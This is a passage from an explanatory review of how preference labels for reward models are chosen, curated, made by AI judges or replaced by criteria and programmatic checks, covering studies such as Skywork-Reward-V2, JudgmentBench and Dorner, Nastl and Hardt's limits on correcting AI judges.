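This can save many labels. For example, if 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a score gap of 1 and the last has a gap of 0.1, an earlier rule that spreads its labels evenly needs a number proportional to 100/0.1², or 10,000. The new rule concentrates on the difficult pair and needs a number proportional to 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. Zhao and Jun also report better results than earlier methods on real preference datasets.

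The rules differ most clearly in how they treat close pairs. In the next table, half of an ensemble makes one prediction and the other half makes another. The last three columns show the order in which each rule would choose the pairs. For Zhao and Jun's rule, the two predictions serve as the ends of the uncertain range.

| Chance that A is better, according to each half | Closest to 50% | Winner still uncertain | Most variation |
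|---|---|---|---|
| 48% and 52% | Joint first | Second | Third |
| 10% and 90% | Joint first | First | First |
| 70% and 99% | Third | Not chosen | Second |

The two responses in the first pair are almost certainly close in quality, so another label would improve the reward model very little. In the second pair, the reward model can't predict which response is better, but the tournament rule can't distinguish this case from the first. In the third pair, it is clear which response is better but not by how much, and the policy's training depends on both.

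Zhao and Jun aim to get every winner right, which may also be the wrong goal for training a policy. Their method uses most of its labels on the smallest gaps between responses, where choosing the wrong one does the least harm. Their proof assumes no exact ties, and in practice a pair with no real difference could keep using labels without ever producing a winner. They leave open how much a better reward model of this kind would improve the policy.

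Choosing pairs carefully doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared selected pairs with random ones in online direct preference optimisation and found little or no benefit from selection. The selection rule first chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then filtered the pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores. According to the study, selection adds little because a modern model already encodes a good deal about what people want, and its fresh responses are varied enough for random pairs to be informative.

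That conclusion rests on one selection rule, two datasets and models with at most 7 billion parameters. It doesn't contradict the DeepMind result, which came from an experiment that used a separate reward model and selected pairs by how much an ensemble disagreed. Both experiments drew their pairs from the latest policy, and Asghari and colleagues found a large gain from this even when they chose the pairs at random. For a team that still labels only its starting model's responses, switching to responses from the latest policy is probably a better first step than adding a selection rule, which it can try afterwards.

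## What happens when AI systems help with or replace the labels

If poor labels are holding a model back, better labels on the same pairs of responses should let it improve again. Developers can give human labellers search engines and AI assistants. They can also have an AI model do the labelling, score responses against written criteria, or use a program to check the answer. Each of these methods tests whether the labels were the limit, although most also change other things.

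### Relabelling 40 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the company Skywork AI gathered 40 million pairs from public preference datasets and tried to work out which labels to trust. They started with 80,000 pairs. For each, an AI model described the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good response would need. Labellers then used this description to check pairs. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They could also consult AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves.

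The team then repeated four steps eight times:

1. They trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones.
2. For each test pair, they looked for similar pairs in the unchecked data. They took eight if the reward model had picked the wrong response, and fewer the more confident it was in the right one.
3. Several language models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.
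4. The new labels joined the training data, along with a new batch of human labels.

The first stage produced up to a million pairs. In the second stage, the team checked the remaining tens of millions without labellers, using two reward models. One was the best model from the first stage, and the other was trained only on human-verified labels. The team kept a pair if the human-trained model agreed with its original label and either the other reward model or the language models did too. About 26 million pairs remained.

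An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

### Twelve million pairs that added nothing

The team compared curated and uncurated data using an early version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage left the reward model no better than the one they started with. With curated pairs, scores kept rising, and the largest gains came in the second stage. The table shows average benchmark scores during the first stage.

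| Training data | Start | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Pairs kept by AI models alone | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Pairs kept with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The last row includes pairs whose original labels the curation had rejected, with winner and loser swapped. The improvement suggests that most of the rejected labels were wrong, because swapping random labels would have made no difference. When people checked a sample from the second stage, they agreed with 92% of the reversed labels and 86% of the kept ones.

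This doesn't show whether the errors were random or shared, because a filter that finds wrong labels catches both kinds. The lack of progress with uncurated data is better evidence. Even if 40% of those 12 million labels were wrong at random, they should have been about as useful as 480,000 correct ones, and the team needed only 290,000 curated pairs to beat the best earlier open model. Random errors are therefore an unlikely explanation. Shared errors, or pairs that had little to do with the tests, are more likely.

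However, the experiment provides little evidence about whether human labels stop helping, because the labels on the 12 million extra pairs came from AI models and other automatic methods. The team had already put all the pairs with original human labels into the first stage.

### Labellers with search engines and AI assistants

In a smaller but more direct test of human labels, the same labellers curated three sets of similar pairs, with a different amount of help for each. Before curation, reward models trained on the three sets differed by at most 0.6 points.

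| What labellers could use | Gain over the starting score of 71.0 |
|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 0.4 points |
| Also the AI-written description | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines and AI assistants, under the full instructions | 3.2 points |

The gain from unaided labelling is smaller than the original difference between the sets, so it may be due to chance. With tools, the same people produced much more useful labels, so missing information seems to have been part of what limited label quality for these pairs. Labellers can use a search engine to check which of two dates is right, but it won't help them decide which of two poems is better.

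Liu and colleagues also measured how often different methods reproduced their human-verified labels.

| Who labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures are biased towards the combined methods, because people had used AI tools to make the labels used as the standard. The examples in the last row also came from the same collection as the test pairs.

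AI help can introduce errors of its own. To save time, the team had language models mark many responses as correct or incorrect before a labeller read them, and noticed strong biases that differed from one model to another. People who accept a persuasive wrong answer may accept a persuasive wrong critique just as easily. The experiment didn't test AI critiques separately, so it can't show how much of the gain came from them rather than from search results or running the code.

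The labelling was fairly cheap. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the team's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, that comes to between $8,000 and $84,000. Other teams may have to pay more per label, since some of these labellers were the team's own researchers, who received no extra pay.

### Better labels or borrowed knowledge?

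Curation also changed which pairs the reward model was trained on. Labellers discarded pairs they couldn't decide on, and the team prioritized objective, uncontroversial ones. The method therefore avoids many close comparisons rather than making them easier to judge.

Filters based on agreement between AI models have a similar effect. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) collected three AI judgements for each pair of grammar corrections and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. Where human labellers reached a consensus, the AI label matched theirs for 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones. The samples contained only 50 pairs each, but the results suggest that the filter kept the clearer pairs.

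The Skywork reward models may also have improved because they learned from the language models that labelled their data. Two results suggest that this wasn't the only cause. Filtering by AI models alone stalled at 74 to 75 points, while the version with human guidance reached 83. The final reward model also averaged 88.6 on the benchmarks, compared with 86.0 for the labelling models voting together. It was better than those models at predicting chatbot users' choices (79.8% against 75.7%), but worse on a test with checkable answers (87.2% against 89.6%).

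However, the labellers who provided the guidance also had AI assistants. Separating the labellers' influence from the AI's would require a version in which labellers had search engines but no AI. The language models were from 2025 or earlier, and the team leaves open whether stronger ones could do the job without people.

The better reward models also produced better policies. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks after training with the new reward model, compared with 34.4 after training with the best of the team's older ones.

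### How far a labelling budget goes

*JudgeLM* (2023) published 100,000 judgements by GPT-4, which cost about $4,000, or four cents each. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues reported that a complete AI-made example cost one to two cents, which covered a small language model writing the prompt and two responses and a larger one comparing the responses 32 times. They estimated that a human-labelled example cost $1.30, so $1,000 bought 769 human examples or about 98,000 AI-made ones for the helpfulness task.

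The team trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with direct preference optimisation. With AI-made data, win rates rose quickly and levelled off after a few hundred dollars of spending. One model got worse at the highest budget for AI-made data. On helpfulness, the best of the three human datasets became competitive only at $13,000, or 10,000 examples, when it beat the best result from AI-made data for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never caught up.

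Training on a small amount of human data could make a model worse. One model's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human examples, didn't recover until about 6,000, and ended at 53% with 12,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest the small dataset damaged a skill the model already had.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the responses differed too. The summarisation labels came from Stiennon and colleagues' project, so the models learned to imitate summaries from 2020. The win rates also came from an AI judge, which may favour policies that learned from another AI judge. The early plateau with AI-made data is still what one would expect from shared errors, since a single model wrote all the responses and a single model compared them.

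*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several systematic errors in AI judges. Their verdicts can depend on how the instructions are worded, which response comes first, and gaps in the judge's knowledge. More labels alone won't remove these errors. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in AI feedback as the difference between the probability that the AI model prefers a response and the probability that people do.

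It isn't obvious how best to combine human and AI labels. When Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between the two kinds, the results were usually worse than with the better kind alone. Driss, Frick and colleagues had more success in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) by giving each training pair its own weight. Their method calculates how a small change in a pair's weight would affect the finished reward model's performance on a small, trusted set of pairs, and adjusts the weight accordingly. A weighted mix of human labels and labels from Gemini 3 Flash worked better than either source alone.

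The weights also helped when all the labels were human. On science, mathematics and coding pairs, weighting about 156,000 choices by chatbot users lowered the reward model's loss by 15%, to 0.578. The unweighted loss must have been about 0.68, barely better than the 0.693 that comes from guessing. When every choice counted equally, the reward model missed most of what it could have learned about these subjects from the users' choices. But finding the weights also required nearly 7,000 trusted pairs.

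### Criteria or comparisons?

Developers can also replace the comparison with a list of scoring criteria, such as one point for citing the right statute and a deduction for an invented case. This can draw attention to details that a labeller might overlook. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 30 legal tasks, with 51 practising lawyers as judges.

The lawyers alternated between comparing documents and scoring them against criteria that other legal experts had written. To know which documents were better without relying on either approach, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write each document at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", by asking for different degrees of depth, precision, completeness and similar qualities.

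| | Direct comparison | Scoring criteria |
|---|---|---|
| The document from the higher level comes out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order of the levels | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations differ much more than the percentages because the researchers pooled about 17 judgements for each pair of levels in a task. The margins are 0.169 for comparisons and 0.042 for criteria. By the 1/m² rule, scoring by criteria would take about 16 times as many judgements to show which level is better. About three-quarters of the individual criteria didn't separate the levels, because documents from different levels received the same score on them.

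But much of the advantage of comparisons may come from lawyers preferring longer documents. The better documents were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker document in some pairs to reverse which was longer, then asked lawyers to compare them again. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Without it, the better document would win about 56% of the time, close to the 54% for criteria, although they didn't make the same correction for the criteria. The extra text may have contained useful analysis, so the lawyers weren't necessarily wrong to prefer it.

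The criteria may also have failed to measure the qualities the researchers varied, such as nuance and willingness to take a position. The legal experts wrote the criteria to check for particular content, structure and style in each document, so different criteria might have done better.

At $125 an hour, the rate assumed for most of the study's lawyers, a comparison costs about $4 and a score about $10. At the $1,000 an hour assumed for lawyers at large firms, they cost $32 and $79. Comparisons can cost more in total than scores when there are many documents, because comparing every pair of ten documents takes 45 judgements and scoring them takes only ten.

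All eight AI models tested also recovered the intended order better through comparisons. Deductions were a particular problem for GPT-5.4, which awarded better documents more points but also deducted more from them. Ignoring the deductions substantially improved its rankings but made little difference to the lawyers' rankings.

The study tested evaluation and didn't train any models. It cites other work in which policies trained with criteria followed instructions better than policies trained with preference-based reward models. Even when criteria rank documents poorly, a developer can use them to find what is wrong with a document. Criteria may therefore be useful in training even when a direct comparison is the better way to choose between documents.

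### Can human labels correct an AI judge?

Evaluators can use a small number of human labels to measure and correct an AI judge's predictable mistakes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed, even with unlimited AI judgements.

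In the usual correction, the AI judge marks a large set of answers as right or wrong, and people mark a small part of the same set. The difference between their averages on the shared answers shows how far to adjust the judge's average for the full set.

Suppose a new model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an AI judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. If the judge accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, the errors cancel out and the model's measured score is 90%, which is correct. But researchers can't know that the errors cancel out without human labels, and because the judge makes mistakes as often as the model, measuring the judge's mistakes is about as hard as measuring the model's.

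If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones, the AI judgements multiply the value of each human label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²).

In this example, ρ² is about 0.2, so 1,000 human labels are worth about 1,250. If all 100 of the judge's mistakes were right answers that it rejected, ρ² would be 0.44 and 1,000 labels would be worth 1,800. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model, so 1,000 labels can't be worth more than 2,000 under those conditions.

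A better judge raises the limit. With the paper's correction method, the limit rises from 2 to 20 if the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model. A judge could be that much more accurate where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

In preference comparisons, the theorem often doesn't apply, because a model that wins half its comparisons scores 50%, and most AI judges agree with people more often than that. The savings can still be small. If the judge agrees with people 75% of the time and errs equally in both directions, ρ² is only 0.25, and 1,000 human labels are worth about 1,330. Doubling their value would take about 85% agreement. In the team's tests with GPT-4 in place of expert judges, the best possible multiplier came close to 2 for some models but never reached it.

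A judge's high accuracy doesn't guarantee correct rankings either. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and all of them get everything right that the judge gets right. One model can then outperform another only by correctly answering more of the questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so it ranks the models in exactly the reverse order. The same applies when crowdworkers replace experts, if the crowdworkers know less than the model they are judging.

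The theorem applies to evaluating models, not training them. Evaluation requires an unbiased estimate of a score, while training only requires labels that favour the better response often enough to improve the policy. An AI model can therefore help train a policy that becomes better than the model itself. But developers still have to find out whether the new policy is better, and for that they may need nearly as many human labels as before.

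### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and coding, a program can often replace the labeller. Suppose two solutions to an equation are identical until the last line, where one drops a minus sign. A hurried labeller might rate them equally, but a program that compares the final answer with the known solution will catch the error every time. The program also shows whether a response is right, which a preference label does not. The check doesn't become less reliable as the policy improves, and repeating it takes almost no compute.

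This probably helps explain why policies in ByteDance's experiment kept improving for longer when a program checked their answers. But these rewards can stop being informative too. If a policy solves 99% of its training problems, nearly all its answers get the same reward, and it needs harder problems to improve further.

Checks also miss errors. A right answer can follow from wrong reasoning, and a program can pass every test and still have a bug. People also have to write the problems and tests, and they can make mistakes there instead of in the labels.

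Automatic checks are much harder to find for other kinds of work. Yang and colleagues point out that the outcome of a court case is a poor measure of a legal brief, because a good brief can lose when the facts are against the client. Nobody can write a test for whether a story is moving or a piece of advice is tactful.

*EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on the decisions of business executives, concludes that human evaluation is still the best way to assess open-ended tasks, although it tried only one AI judge. Such an evaluation is hard to repeat for each new model because the original experts may no longer be available and a different group would give different scores.
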